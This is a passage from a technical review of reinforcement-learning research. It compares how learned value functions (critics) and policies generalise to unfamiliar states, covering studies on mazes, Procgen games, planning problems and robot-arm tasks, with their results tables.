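The largest β is over 3,000 times the smallest. Some variation is expected because the right step depends on how steep the critic is. But finding a suitable β may require trial runs, which offline learning is meant to avoid. Test-time training also used more computation, running for up to 2 million gradient steps, while the other agents stopped at 500,000 in the kitchen tasks and 1 million elsewhere.

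Some of these gains may come from better decisions in familiar states. The IQL agents learned their policies with AWR, which leaves much of the critic's information unused even in those states. OPEX and test-time training both follow the critic's gradient, so they could improve decisions in both familiar and unfamiliar states. Starting from DDPG+BC policies, or measuring the gains separately for each kind of state, would show how much of the improvement comes from better generalisation.

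### The same maze in different coordinates

An additional experiment isolates generalisation more cleanly because it has no critic. The four-legged robot's state consists of its x and y coordinates in the maze and 27 numbers that describe its body. Park and colleagues replaced each coordinate with 32 numbers. For x they chose 32 evenly spaced points c₁ to c₃₂ across the maze, a distance δ apart, and calculated

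tanh((x − cᵢ) / δ)

for each point. The result is close to −1 if the robot is well to the left of the point and close to 1 if it is well to the right, and changes quickly only near the point itself. The new description contains exactly the same information, since x can be worked out from the 32 numbers.

They then trained one policy on each description by behaviour cloning. The policy with the new description had a much lower visited-state error and reached its goals far more often, but testing on held-out data would not have revealed this, because the training and held-out errors of the two policies were nearly identical. Changing the coordinates changes which states have similar inputs, and therefore how an update in one state affects the network's behaviour in another.

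### What the policy's failures leave open

The experiments don't show that an agent should rely on its critic in unfamiliar states where its policy is wrong, because Park and colleagues never compared the critic's estimates with true values in the states their agents reached. In the online experiment, the critic was also learning from the new data, so the policy may have improved in those states because the critic had corrected its own mistakes.

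The success of OPEX suggests, indirectly, that in many tasks the critic's gradient pointed in a useful direction for actions close to the policy's own. This is a weaker property than accurate values, and the poor scores with a small penalty suggest that the gradient may not be useful for actions further away.

### Values that leak through walls

Kang, Kim and Oh (2026), in *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, examined the learned values directly and reached a different diagnosis. Their agents learn a state value V(s, g) for each state s and goal g, which should be higher when the agent needs fewer steps to reach the goal. Kang and colleagues plotted these values for a maze and found that an ordinary network gave high values to places that were close to the goal in a straight line but separated from it by a wall. They call this *overgeneralisation*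 and describe it as a fundamental bottleneck.

Suppose the goal is one metre away on the other side of a wall, but the robot has to walk 60 steps to get round the wall. The coordinates on the two sides are almost the same, so a network that gives similar values to similar coordinates will give the robot's position a high value. A robot whose policy is trained on these values may walk up to the wall and stay there. A robot that used them to improve its actions at decision time would have the same problem.

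To find the cause, Kang and colleagues compared two learning methods. One was a version of IQL that learns state values with an ordinary network. The other, quasimetric RL, has its own learning objective and a network whose output behaves like a travel distance, so a detour can never be shorter than the direct route. Quasimetric RL's values didn't leak through walls. When they swapped the networks, the IQL method leaked much less, while quasimetric RL became unstable. They concluded that the network design, rather than the learning objective, prevented the leak. But the specialised network tended to do worse than an ordinary one on robot-arm tasks.

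The Latent Alignment Network (LAN) turns the state into one list of 64 numbers and the goal into another. The value is minus the straight-line distance between the two lists. Two places on either side of a wall can have very different lists, even though their coordinates are close.

Kang and colleagues also checked whether the values rose along expert routes to the goal. They measured the fraction of state pairs on each route in which the later state had the higher value. A perfect value function scores 1 and random values score about 0.5. As the discount factor approached 1, the score of ordinary networks fell quickly, in some cases to nearly 0.5, while LAN's remained high. Long mazes require discount factors this close to 1, because a reward 1,000 steps away keeps 37 per cent of its value when γ = 0.999 but only 0.004 per cent when γ = 0.99. The test covers only states on expert routes,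 and they note that a high score is necessary for strong performance but not sufficient.

The full method, LAVL, combines LAN, a penalty on sudden changes in value between neighbouring states, and a two-level policy. The upper level chooses a subgoal between 10 and 100 steps ahead, and the lower level chooses actions to reach it. LAVL had the best results on 20 of 22 datasets. Its average success rate was 94 per cent in medium mazes and 85 per cent in giant ones. The rates were 87 and 21 per cent for HIQL, an earlier method with a similar two-level policy but an ordinary value network.

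### Whether the two diagnoses conflict

Kang and colleagues also varied the value network and the policy separately, so the two effects can be compared. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Task | One-level policy, ordinary network | One-level policy, LAN | Two-level policy, ordinary network | Two-level policy, LAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 72 | 88 | 96 | 97 |
| Large maze | 16 | 52 | 91 | 92 |
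| Giant maze | 0 | 1 | 65 | 83 |
| Arm with one cube | 53 | 68 | 15 | 79 |
| Arm with drawer, window and locks | 42 | 64 | 38 | 87 |

In these mazes, a better policy structure helped more than a better value network. LAN alone barely helped in the giant maze, but a two-level policy reached 65 per cent with the ordinary network's values. This fits Park and colleagues' finding that agents often fail to make full use of their learned values. In the arm tasks, by contrast, a second policy level lowered success with the ordinary network and raised it with LAN. The last column somewhat overstates LAN's effect because it also includes a different encoding of the subgoals and, outside the cube task, the penalty on sudden changes. For the bottom row, another of Kang and colleagues' tables lists 69 instead of 38 for the two-level policy with an ordinary network, so the gain in that task may be much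 smaller.

The answer also depends on the data. The maze results in the table come from long recorded runs towards distant goals. When the dataset contained only short runs, the agent had to combine them to estimate how far away a goal was. With these short runs, the two-level policy succeeded in 2 per cent of attempts in the giant maze with an ordinary network and 68 per cent with LAN. The penalty on sudden changes raised the LAN figure to 78 per cent.

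LAN does not always outperform an ordinary network either. Kang and colleagues compared the two using another learning objective, at three settings of a temperature parameter. At the lowest setting, the ordinary network succeeded in 24 per cent of attempts with one cube and LAN in 5 per cent. At the two higher settings, LAN matched or beat the ordinary network.

The two studies looked at different failures. Park and colleagues measured the policy's actions in states that the agent itself reached, some of them outside the data. Kang and colleagues trained their values partly on goals drawn at random from the whole dataset, so a place on the wrong side of a wall, paired with such a goal, is close to a fresh sample from the training distribution. The leak is therefore an error in value learning, and it can occur before the agent reaches any unfamiliar state. Value learning also limited the agent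 in the exception that Park and colleagues found, the maze with a distant reward.

Each study also held fixed what the other varied. Park and colleagues used standard networks for all their critics, so they couldn't measure how much a different design would help. Kang and colleagues trained LAVL's policies by AWR, which did worst in Park and colleagues' comparison. Their learned state values didn't take an action as input, so a policy couldn't follow a gradient with respect to the action. An experiment that tested several critic designs with several extraction methods, and checked both the values and the actions in the states the agent reaches, would settle more than either study does.

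### Errors that remain with a billion transitions

In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) removed most of the difficulties that the 2024 study had identified. They generated up to a billion transitions per task, used simple numerical states instead of images, allowed more flexible policies and left out goals that might require generalisation beyond the data. None of the four standard methods they tested solved all four tasks, and every method failed completely at rearranging eight cubes. Larger networks, with up to 591 million parameters, did not solve the problem.

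An experiment with a simple game, a combination lock, linked part of the failure to value learning. The agent moves along a line of states and must remember which of two actions is correct in each. The correct action takes it one state forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. The dataset covered every state and action. One agent used ordinary temporal-difference updates, which pass values back one step at a time. Another passed them back 64 steps at a time, so a lock with 4,096 states needed about 64 successive updates instead of 4,096. The one-step agent's performance fell faster as the lock grew longer, and its value errors increased with distance from the end.

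Longer updates also improved results on many of the robot tasks, with the network and the rest of the training objective unchanged. But on the task with eight cubes, agents succeeded only with a two-level policy. Long tasks can therefore cause separate problems for the values and the policy, even when the data cover the states well.

In the lock game, both agents had similar temporal-difference errors, which measure how closely each value estimate agrees with the reward and estimates that follow it. But the one-step agent's values were much further from the true values, which an engineer monitoring only the temporal-difference error would not have noticed.

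## Experiments on how values and policies carry over to new situations

Park and colleagues ran each experiment within a single environment and task. Few studies of new levels, goals or tasks compare the policy and the critic directly. More often, researchers measure only one of them, or look at how training a critic affects the policy that learns alongside it.

### New goals in a small grid

*Extrapolation in Gridworld Markov-Decision Processes* (Charniak, 2020) makes one of the most direct comparisons of how learned values and policies carry over to new states. A simulated robot has 100 moves to find a goal in an open room of 5 × 5 cells. It trains on 1 to 16 games, which differ in the positions of the robot and the goal. Every test game puts the goal in a cell that never held it in training, so every test state is new. Charniak trained one simple network with Q-learning and another with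 REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, and repeated each experiment 20 times. The table gives the percentage of test games that the robot solved. The last two columns show results for modified versions of the REINFORCE robot.

| Training games | Q-learning | REINFORCE | REINFORCE, robot-centred view | REINFORCE, robot-centred view and symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 18 | 35 | 89 |
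| 2 | 5 | 20 | 62 | 91 |
| 4 | 9 | 26 | 88 | 97 |
| 8 | 7 | 24 | 93 | 100 |
| 16 | 5 | 28 | 90 | 100 |

The Q-learning robot always took the greedy action, and in almost every test game it got stuck in a loop. The highest-valued action in one cell was a step up, and in the cell above it was a step down. REINFORCE picks actions at random according to the policy's probabilities, so it can escape such a loop, which may explain much of its lead. Charniak mentions that adding some randomness to the Q-learning robot's choices greatly improved its results, but left that version out of the study because it also behaved oddly.

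In their basic form, both methods produced robots that were worse at finding a new goal than a robot moving at random, which would solve roughly 80 per cent of these games within 100 moves. The network's input was a map of the room, and two maps with the robot in the same cell look almost identical wherever the goal is. The robot therefore tended to head for a goal from its training.

In the robot-centred view, the map moves so that the robot is always in the middle. A wall on the robot's left appears in the same place on the map whichever cell the robot is in, so what the network learns about one wall applies to all of them. Charniak also built rotations and mirror images into the network, so that what it learns about walls on the left applies to walls on the right. With both changes, a robot that had trained on a single game solved 89 per cent of the test games. REINFORCE led Q-learning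 by at most 23 percentage points, while the robot-centred view added as much as 69. Charniak didn't try either change with Q-learning, so we don't know whether a critic would have gained as much.

### Why values need details that policies can ignore

Larger experiments mostly use Procgen's generated games, usually with 200 training levels. Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, describe two levels of the Procgen game Ninja. Both start with the same arrangement of platforms and bombs against different backgrounds, and the correct action in both is to move right. But an agent needs 24 steps to finish one level and 50 for the other. The reward for finishing is 10, so with γ = 0.99 the starting positions are worth about 7.9 and 6.1.

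The agent sees only part of the level at a time, so nothing on the screen shows how long a new level will be. But the network can learn the length of a training level by memorising its background. Raileanu and Fergus found signs of this in agents trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used actor-critic method that limits how far each update can change the policy. After training on 200 levels, the estimated value rose almost in a straight line during one Ninja level, as expected if the network had memorised how many steps remained. After training on 10,000 levels, it did not. In two other games, agents that trained on more levels scored higher on new ones, although their value estimates fitted the training data less well.

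PPO's policy and critic usually share most of their network, so details memorised for the critic can affect the policy. Raileanu and Fergus therefore gave the critic its own network and trained the policy network to both choose actions and predict advantages. This method, DAAC, scored 62 per cent higher than PPO on new levels. A version that predicted state values instead of advantages in the policy network did worse than DAAC. The predicted advantages showed no clear trend over the course of a level.

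These results are about state values. The length of a level changes the values of all actions by a similar amount, so the problem should be milder for an agent that only compares actions. Raileanu and Fergus acknowledge they have no firm theoretical argument for why predicting advantages helps.

### Memorising critics and useful features

Moon, Lee and Song (2022), in *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, used *stiffness* to measure memorisation by the critic. Stiffness is the cosine of the angle between the gradients of the critic's training loss in two states. When it is high, an update that improves the value estimate in one state also tends to improve it in the other. Average stiffness fell as they increased the number of training levels towards 200, which suggests that the critic relied more on memorising individual states.

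This seems to contradict Raileanu and Fergus, who found less memorisation with more levels, but their experiments started at 200 levels, where Moon and colleagues stopped. Moon and colleagues also point out that for a fixed amount of training, more levels mean less experience of each one. Adding levels may therefore make it harder at first for a critic to learn what they have in common, and may prevent memorisation only once there are many more of them. No single experiment covers the whole range of level counts with one measure, so this explanation is tentative.

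Moon and colleagues then tried to make the critic memorise less. Lowering the critic's γ from 0.999 to 0.995, or penalising large value estimates, improved average scores on both training and new levels, but the value estimates stopped rising too early. Their method, DCPG, updates the critic less often than the policy and uses more data for each update. The table gives average scores on new levels of 16 games, as a percentage of PPO's score.

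| Method | Arrangement of policy and critic | Score |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Shared network, trained together | 100 |
| DAAC | Separate networks; the policy network also predicts advantages | 137 |
| PPG (phasic policy gradient) | Separate networks; the policy network periodically learns to predict values | 160 |
| DCPG | Shared network; the critic learns less often, from more data | 185 |
| DDCPG | Same as DCPG, but the network also learns to recognise valid transitions | 202 |

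DAAC scored lower here than in Raileanu and Fergus's tests, where it beat PPG. Raileanu and Fergus tuned its settings for each game, while Moon and colleagues used one set for all games. The two best methods share a network between policy and critic, so sharing alone doesn't harm the policy. How and when the critic learns seems to matter more.

The benefit also varied by game. In BigFish, the average return rose from 3.4 with PPO to 25.9 with DDCPG, but in CoinRun it fell slightly, from 8.8 to 8.4. The policy chose the actions in all these tests, so the scores measure how well a critic helps a policy learn useful features, not how well the critic itself would choose actions in a new level.

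### How temporal-difference learning encourages memorisation

In *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022) offer an explanation for why critics memorise. If a critic overrates every state by the same amount, each estimate is close to its target, because the target includes the next state's estimate, which is also too high. If the critic alternately overrates and underrates states along the robot's path, each estimate is far from its target, so the updates are large.

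Lyle and colleagues make this precise for values stored in a table. They split the error into patterns across the states. Each pattern has a number λ, the factor by which it is multiplied when every state's entry is replaced by the average entry of the states that follow. After training for a time t, the fraction of a pattern that remains is

exp(−t(1 − γλ))

An error that is the same in every state has λ = 1, and one that changes sign at every step has λ = −1. With γ = 0.99 and t = 1, 99 per cent of the constant error remains but only 14 per cent of the alternating one. If the critic learned from complete returns instead, 37 per cent of each would remain.

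Temporal-difference learning therefore fits sharp differences between neighbouring states first and broad patterns last. A network that must fit these differences early in training may learn to treat each state separately, which leaves it little to carry over to new states. To test this, Lyle and colleagues updated a network on one state at a time and recorded how its outputs changed in other states. They summarised the results as an *update rank*, which is high if each update affects mainly its own state, as in a lookup table, and low if updates affect many states in similar ways.

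In Atari games with frequent rewards, the update rank of Q-learning networks rose during training, and the trained networks generalised less between states than untrained ones. In Procgen, Lyle and colleagues compared the actors and critics of agents trained on ten levels. DAAC's separate critic had a higher update rank than the actors in every game, at least early in training. This is evidence that the policy shares more between states, but it was measured on the training levels. An update that affects many states may also affect them wrongly, as when Charniak's robots headed for old goals.

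A fresh network can avoid the early targets by learning from a fully trained one, a method called *distillation*. In Atari games, Lyle and colleagues trained some new networks to reproduce the old network's action values and others to imitate its actions. Both kinds chose actions more consistently than the original when noise was added to the image, and the imitators were the most consistent. In Procgen, they distilled PPO policies using only states recorded in the training levels. The new policies did significantly better on new levels in five games, including BigFish and Climber, but the effect varied a lot between games.

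Lyle (2022), in *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, adds that networks gradually lose their ability to fit new targets during reinforcement learning. This may be another reason distillation succeeds, since the new network starts with that ability intact.

### An actor and a critic with different goals

An agent can also play a new level skilfully but head for the wrong place. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained PPO agents on a version of CoinRun, a Procgen game in which the agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to a random place, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end.

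Researchers compared the critic's value estimates for 950 images from different parts of the levels, with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, but the coin made no discernible difference, so the critic had learned to associate reward with the end of the level.

They then made the end wall permeable. The actor kept moving right and passed through the wall all 114 times it got there, even though the critic's estimate was highest just in front of the wall. An agent that followed its critic would have stopped there or turned back. The actor had learned to move right and the critic to value the wall, and neither had learned to look for the coin.

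In the training levels, moving right always led to the wall and the coin. The actor could do well without recognising either, but the critic had to estimate the distance to the reward, and the wall was a reliable guide to that distance. Using the critic to correct the actor would therefore have changed the agent's behaviour without getting it to the coin. More varied training was much more effective, as agents missed the coin far less often when it was randomly placed in just 2 per cent of the training levels.

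### Experience that covers more situations

An agent that collects its own data can get more varied data by exploring. Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023), in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, tested this in a 5 × 5 grid with action values stored in a table. In training, the agent always started in one corner and had to reach the next corner along the same side. In the test, it started in a corner on the opposite side.

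They compared two ways to explore. The simpler one usually takes the greedy action but sometimes picks an action at random. The other takes the action with the highest

Q(s, a) + c · √(log t / N(s, a))

where t is the number of steps so far, N(s, a) is how often the agent has tried the action in that state, and c is a constant. The second term favours actions that the agent has rarely tried. Both agents soon behaved optimally from the training start. In 100 trials, the agent with the bonus also reliably found the best route from the test start, while the other did worse and its results varied widely.

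A table can't generalise from one state to another, so the better agent succeeded because it had already visited the states it needed. These included the test's starting state, although no training episode had begun there. Agarwal and colleagues described the same effect of coverage for policy gradients, whereas this agent learns values.

Jiang and colleagues trained several critics on Procgen and sent the agent towards states where the critics disagreed. Each critic learned a whole distribution of returns instead of an average. This helped to separate uncertainty that more data could remove from uncertainty that would remain, such as not knowing which level the agent was in. Their method, EDE, was the first model-free method based on action values to reach the state of the art on Procgen, ahead of strong policy-based methods. Earlier methods of EDE's kind had made little progress there,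 and these results suggest that this was partly because they explored poorly.

An offline agent can't explore, so it depends on the variety in its dataset. In *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Mediratta, You and colleagues (2024) found that popular offline methods did not beat behaviour cloning in new environments. *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the opposite for teams of agents, with an offline reinforcement-learning method doing best on held-out tasks in each of its four environments.

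The 2026 study suggests that the difference arose because its datasets were of mixed quality, and cloning works better with expert data. Still, in two of the environments, an offline method called Oryx did best, while conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers the values of actions missing from the data, did worse than cloning.

Recent progress on Procgen has come partly from learned models. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) trains an agent on situations generated by a model of the game, focusing on those it can learn most from. The method beat the offline reinforcement-learning methods it was compared with on new levels of all seven games tested. In CoinRun, where the only reward is 10 for reaching the coin, a cloned policy averaged 5.3, so it reached the coin in about half of the new levels. Moon and colleagues also note that a version of MuZero had generalised better than methods without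 a model, though it used a larger network. A model gives the agent more varied experience, so these gains don't show whether its policy or its critic generalised better.

### Actions the teacher never took

A critic that fits its training data well may still be useless for choosing actions. In *Per-Domain Generalizing Policies*, Müller, Oster and colleagues (2026) trained networks on optimal solutions to small planning problems, such as stacking blocks or delivering goods, and tested them on larger ones. One kind of network predicted the cost of finishing from a state, and the other predicted the cost of finishing after each available action. The second kind is an action-value function in which lower numbers are better.

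The action-value networks were accurate for the actions in the solutions, with an average error across ten types of problem of between 0.5 and 2.2, depending on the network design. But the predicted costs of other actions differed from those of the solution actions by only 0.7 to 1.0 on average, and were often identical, so the agent often chose at random. The solutions recorded only what the teacher did, so nothing in the training data showed that another action would be worse.

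Müller and colleagues added a penalty whenever the predicted cost of an action the teacher had not taken was less than one unit above the optimal cost. For one network design, the table gives the largest problem size each agent reached before its success rate fell below 30 per cent. The test stopped at size 100.

| Problem | State values | Action values | Action values with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
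| Blocksworld | 52 | 5 | 54 |
| Ferry | 100 | 30 | 100 |
| Logistics | 47 | 50 | 100 |
| Rovers | 53 | 36 | 100 |
| Transport | 72 | 46 | 100 |

The state-value agent had the advantage of a correct model, the rules of the problem. It used them to compute the state that would follow each action, and then compared the values of those states. With the penalty, the action-value agent did as well or better without looking ahead. On a separate set of difficult problems, it solved 58 per cent, compared with 27 per cent for the state-value agent and 55 per cent for LAMA-first, an established planning program.

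With the penalty, the critic learns which action the teacher preferred, information that behaviour cloning uses automatically. The penalty can make the values less accurate, because it treats all but one action as worse even when several are equally good. The agent still generalised far better, because the critic now ranked the teacher's action first.

### Pessimism and symmetry

Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026) argue in *Generalization in offline RL* that the pattern of pessimism about actions missing from the data matters more for generalisation than the amount. Other researchers have argued that too much of this pessimism harms generalisation.

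Their example is an arm with a shoulder and an elbow. The shoulder can be anywhere on a circle, and the arm has to bring its hand to the centre. If the whole arm moves round the circle, the same turning forces at the joints still bring the hand to the centre, so the optimal action values don't change. This is a *symmetry* of the task. The agent trains with the shoulder in four positions, 90 degrees apart, and then has to reach the centre from positions in between.

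Pessimism can break this symmetry. Suppose the dataset includes an action when the shoulder is at the top of the circle but not when it is on the right. A conservative critic will lower the action's value only on the right. The network then wrongly learns that the action's value depends on the shoulder's position, and may apply this pattern to new positions.

Weltevrede and colleagues prove two results for infinitely wide networks trained to reproduce a given set of pessimistic values. The first is that the greedy policy is optimal in new positions with high probability if the values have the same symmetry as the task in the training positions, and the highest value of an optimal action exceeds that of any other action by a certain margin. This holds for any amount of pessimism, and the required margin doesn't depend on that amount. The second result is that in some tasks, mildly pessimistic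 values without the symmetry give optimal behaviour in training but are guaranteed to fail in new positions, while far more pessimistic symmetric values succeed.

They tested this with ordinary networks on the arm, using 100 new shoulder positions and 50 training runs per setting. For the symmetric values, they subtracted the same amount from every action except the best one. For the asymmetric values, they changed the values of two poor actions in a way that depended on the shoulder's position. The table gives average returns, and the best possible return is about 1.

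| Largest reduction in value | Symmetric, training | Symmetric, new positions | Asymmetric, training | Asymmetric, new positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.23 |

The row for a reduction of 1 gives the clearest comparison, because both networks were perfect in training but one scored 0.99 in new positions and the other 0.68. With a reduction of 10, the asymmetric network also did badly in training, so poor generalisation does not fully explain its low score. Increasing symmetric pessimism from 0.01 to 1 improved generalisation, probably because it widened the action gap.

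A real offline agent learns its values from data, which may not be symmetric. Weltevrede and colleagues collected ten runs with the shoulder in a single position and used them to train IQL agents, which acted with a learned policy, and CQL agents, which took the greedy action according to their critic. They then added a *consistency loss*, which penalises changes in a network's output when the arm is rotated by 90 degrees. The table gives average returns in new positions over 20 training runs.

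| Data | IQL policy | CQL critic | IQL policy with consistency loss | CQL critic with consistency loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Mixed | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Poor | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.60 |

Without the consistency loss, the agent with a policy and the agent with a critic performed almost equally well. Adding the symmetry improved both by much more than the initial difference between them, as the robot-centred view did in Charniak's grid. With the symmetry added, the policy did better than the critic on mixed or poor data, but the two agents also used different learning algorithms, so this may not be a general advantage of policies.

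The consistency loss requires knowing the symmetry in advance, and few tasks have one as simple as a rotation. More varied data can sometimes improve generalisation too, as the randomly placed coins did in CoinRun. Adding rotated copies of the arm's data also helped, bringing the IQL policy to 0.94 with expert data and 0.68 with mixed data.

Weltevrede and colleagues also applied the consistency loss to the IQL agent's critic alone, but saw no clear improvement. The critic only weighted the recorded actions, which all came from one shoulder position. The agent never used its critic in a new position, so the experiment doesn't show whether a more symmetric critic could have corrected the policy's choices there.

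## Experiments that improve actions with a fixed value function

Several research groups have let agents choose actions with a critic and compared the results with a trained policy's. Ideally, such an experiment would freeze both networks, change only how the agent picks actions, and measure performance in familiar and unseen states separately. The experiments so far fall short of this in different ways.

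### Reinforcement sampling on five small games

Kong and colleagues tested reinforcement sampling on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, with PPO as the baseline. They trained each agent on 10 million samples per game and repeated the training five times. Their agent reweighted its policy by the sign rule, which depends only on whether an action's advantage is positive or negative. The table gives the average return near the end of training.

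| Game | PPO | Reinforcement sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 22.1 | 98.1 |
| Breakout | 679 | 2,287 |
| Freeway | 48.9 | 62.2 |
| Seaquest | 126 | 372 |
| Space Invaders | 1,053 | 4,601 |

These gains are large, but they don't show that the critic generalised to states where the policy failed, because the two agents differed in several other ways. Kong and colleagues added a penalty on large features to their network, which is meant to help the values generalise. Their policy learned by copying the reweighted probabilities, whereas PPO uses a policy gradient. The reweighted policy also chose the actions during training, so the two agents collected different data. Better data could have improved the policy even if reweighting didn't help in unseen states.

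The critic also kept learning, so it could correct its errors. The scores come from the games the agents were training on, with no held-out states. Freezing both networks after training and then playing with and without reweighting at decision time would have shown how much it contributed. It may have contributed little by then, since the policy had been learning to copy the reweighted choices.

### One critic for every method

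Zhou and colleagues came closer to a clean test with QGF, which uses the critic's gradient to guide a flow policy as it generates an action. Every method in their main comparison used the same critic, trained by IQL on 100 million recorded transitions. IQL learns values without using the policy, so differences between the policies could not affect the critic.

All 20 tasks use a simulated robot arm. Five involve three cubes, five involve four cubes, five involve a 4 × 4 puzzle, and five take place in a scene with several objects. The policy chose five actions at a time, so each decision required a search over many dimensions. The table gives percentage success rates for some of the methods, averaged over ten training runs. All the methods that use the critic at decision time start from a cloned flow policy.

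| Method | When it uses the critic | Three cubes | Four cubes | Puzzle | Scene | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QGF | Decision time | 70 | 7 | 48 | 87 | 53 |
| Efficient diffusion policy (EDP) | Training | 74 | 14 | 38 | 78 | 51 |
| QGF with the full chain rule | Decision time | 62 | 10 | 33 | 88 | 48 |
| Gradient at the unfinished action | Decision time | 50 | 4 | 34 | 87 | 44 |
| Q-learning with adjoint matching (QAM) | Training | 30 | 4 | 40 | 90 | 41 |
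| Gradient through all denoising steps | Decision time | 61 | 8 | 18 | 68 | 39 |
| Flow Q-learning | Training | 31 | 1 | 17 | 74 | 31 |
| Gradient steps on the finished action | Decision time | 19 | 0 | 7 | 21 | 12 |

QGF had the highest average, but EDP was only two points behind. EDP trains its policy to maximise the critic's value, using the same one-step estimate of the finished action as QGF. EDP did better in both cube environments, and QGF did better in the other two. Zhou and colleagues tried nine guidance weights for QGF but five settings for EDP, so a two-point lead is weak evidence that it is better to use the critic to improve actions at decision time than during policy training. The practical advantage of QGF is that an engineer can change the guidance weight without retraining the policy.

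Gradient steps on the finished action did much worse. This method resembles OPEX, which did well in many of Park and colleagues' tasks. In every environment, the best step size was the smallest of the three that Zhou and colleagues tried, so larger steps probably moved the action to where the critic was unreliable. Under QGF, the policy keeps pulling the action towards actions in the data while the critic pushes it towards higher values, which may be why QGF could make larger changes safely.

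### Higher estimated values, lower success

Zhou and colleagues also recorded the critic's estimates for the actions each method chose. For most methods, higher estimates roughly corresponded to higher success rates. However, the method that takes the gradient at the unfinished action had the highest estimates, above even those of best-of-N, but its average success rate was nine points below QGF's.

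Both methods used the same critic and the same cloned policy, so the critic must have overrated some of the actions that the less successful method found. In 256 observations from the 20 tasks, Zhou and colleagues measured how far each gradient method's actions were from the nearest action in the dataset and from the choices of best-of-N. The less successful method's actions were the furthest from both. They didn't measure the true value of each action, but high estimates, unfamiliar actions and low success together are what one would expect if the agent was exploiting the critic's errors.

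The method fell behind QGF mainly in two environments, by 20 points with three cubes and by 14 points in the puzzle. It was level with QGF in the scene. Whether following a critic's gradient in this way hurts performance can therefore depend on the environment.

Raising QGF's guidance weight greatly improved success in most environments, but QGF also did worse when the weight was too large. When Zhou and colleagues combined QGF with best-of-N, the best guidance weight was 3 to 12 times smaller than for QGF alone. It seems that an agent can optimise against a critic only so much before the critic's errors outweigh the gains, and that guidance and selection both count towards that limit.

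Training a policy on the critic can have a similar effect. *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* compares three policies for a four-legged robot that has to move a ball. The researchers marked out a region that contained about 95 per cent of a cloned policy's actions. The cloned policy chose actions outside this region 7 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for a policy trained to maximise the critic's value and 31 per cent for one trained by a form of advantage-weighted regression. The critic tended to give higher values to actions outside the region. However, the researchers drew the region in a two-dimensional projection of the actions, so it is only a rough guide to which actions were unfamiliar.

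### How many candidates to compare

Best-of-N makes it easy to vary the amount of computation while keeping the policy and critic fixed. *Decoupling Policy Extraction* reports such a test with a cloned flow policy. The table gives percentage success rates for a two-cube task and a 4 × 4 puzzle. The transitive critic learns the values of long routes by combining shorter ones.

| Candidates | Two cubes, IQL critic | Two cubes, transitive critic | Puzzle, IQL critic |
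|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 69 | 19 | 32 |
| 4 | 77 | 26 | 64 |
| 8 | 69 | 19 | 76 |
| 16 | 69 | 12 | 78 |
| 32 | 62 | 11 | 76 |

Letting the critic choose between two candidate actions raised success with the cubes from 5 to 69 per cent. The agent makes many choices in each run, so a modest improvement in each one can greatly increase its chance of finishing. When the agent picked one of 32 candidates at random, it succeeded only 7 per cent of the time, which shows that the gain came from the critic's ranking.

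With the cubes, both critics did best with four candidates. In the puzzle, success levelled off at around eight. A likely cause is that drawing more candidates also turns up more actions that the critic overrates. Computing time wasn't the limit, because the hardware processed the candidates in parallel and a decision took about half a millisecond whether there were two candidates or 32.

With the IQL critic, the best number of candidates ranged from 1 to 32 across 30 tasks in six environments. It was 1 in four of the tasks, so the critic's ranking didn't help in those tasks. The researchers chose the number for each task using the average score of the same five training runs that they report, which makes the reported scores somewhat too high.

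Zhou and colleagues found that QGF outperformed best-of-4 but did slightly worse than best-of-16. Combining QGF with best-of-4 matched best-of-16. They describe best-of-N as requiring far more computation than QGF, but counting network passes suggests a smaller difference. Their policy takes ten denoising steps, and their two critics are each about the same size as the policy. Best-of-4 therefore needs 40 passes through the policy and 8 through the critics, while QGF needs 10 through the policy and up to 40 forward and backward passes through the critics. That is up to about 50 passes for each method. Best-of-16 and the combination of QGF with best-of-4 each need nearly 200. On this estimate, QGF performs almost as well as best-of-16 with about a quarter of the computation, but adding best-of-4 to QGF removes that saving.

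### Better critics and critics that keep learning

Zhou and colleagues tested whether errors in the critic limit the gain by training critics on 25, 50 or 100 per cent of the data while keeping the cloned policy the same. In some tasks, critics trained on less data led to lower success. When the team instead reduced the policy's data and kept the critic fixed, success hardly changed. QGF can apparently make up for a weaker policy more easily than for a weaker critic.

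They also replaced the IQL critic with one trained by QAM. QAM's critic learns from actions that QAM's own policy proposes, and this version averaged the estimates of ten networks instead of taking the lower of two. QGF did much better with this critic than with the IQL critic. It also outperformed the policy that QAM had trained alongside the critic, so in this case the trained policy had not captured all the improvement the critic could provide.

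On the three-cube tasks, Zhou and colleagues increased the size of both the policy and the critic from 0.8 million to 3.2 million parameters. QGF's success rate nearly quadrupled, while QAM's did not improve. With 12.7 million parameters, both methods overfitted and QAM failed completely. Because both networks grew together, the experiment doesn't show which one produced QGF's gain.

*QPILOTS* tests a similar form of guidance with a critic that keeps learning. The agents trained offline on 50 tasks and practised online for 500,000 steps. The table gives average success rates in per cent before and after the online practice. The researchers took the results for the other methods from an earlier paper.

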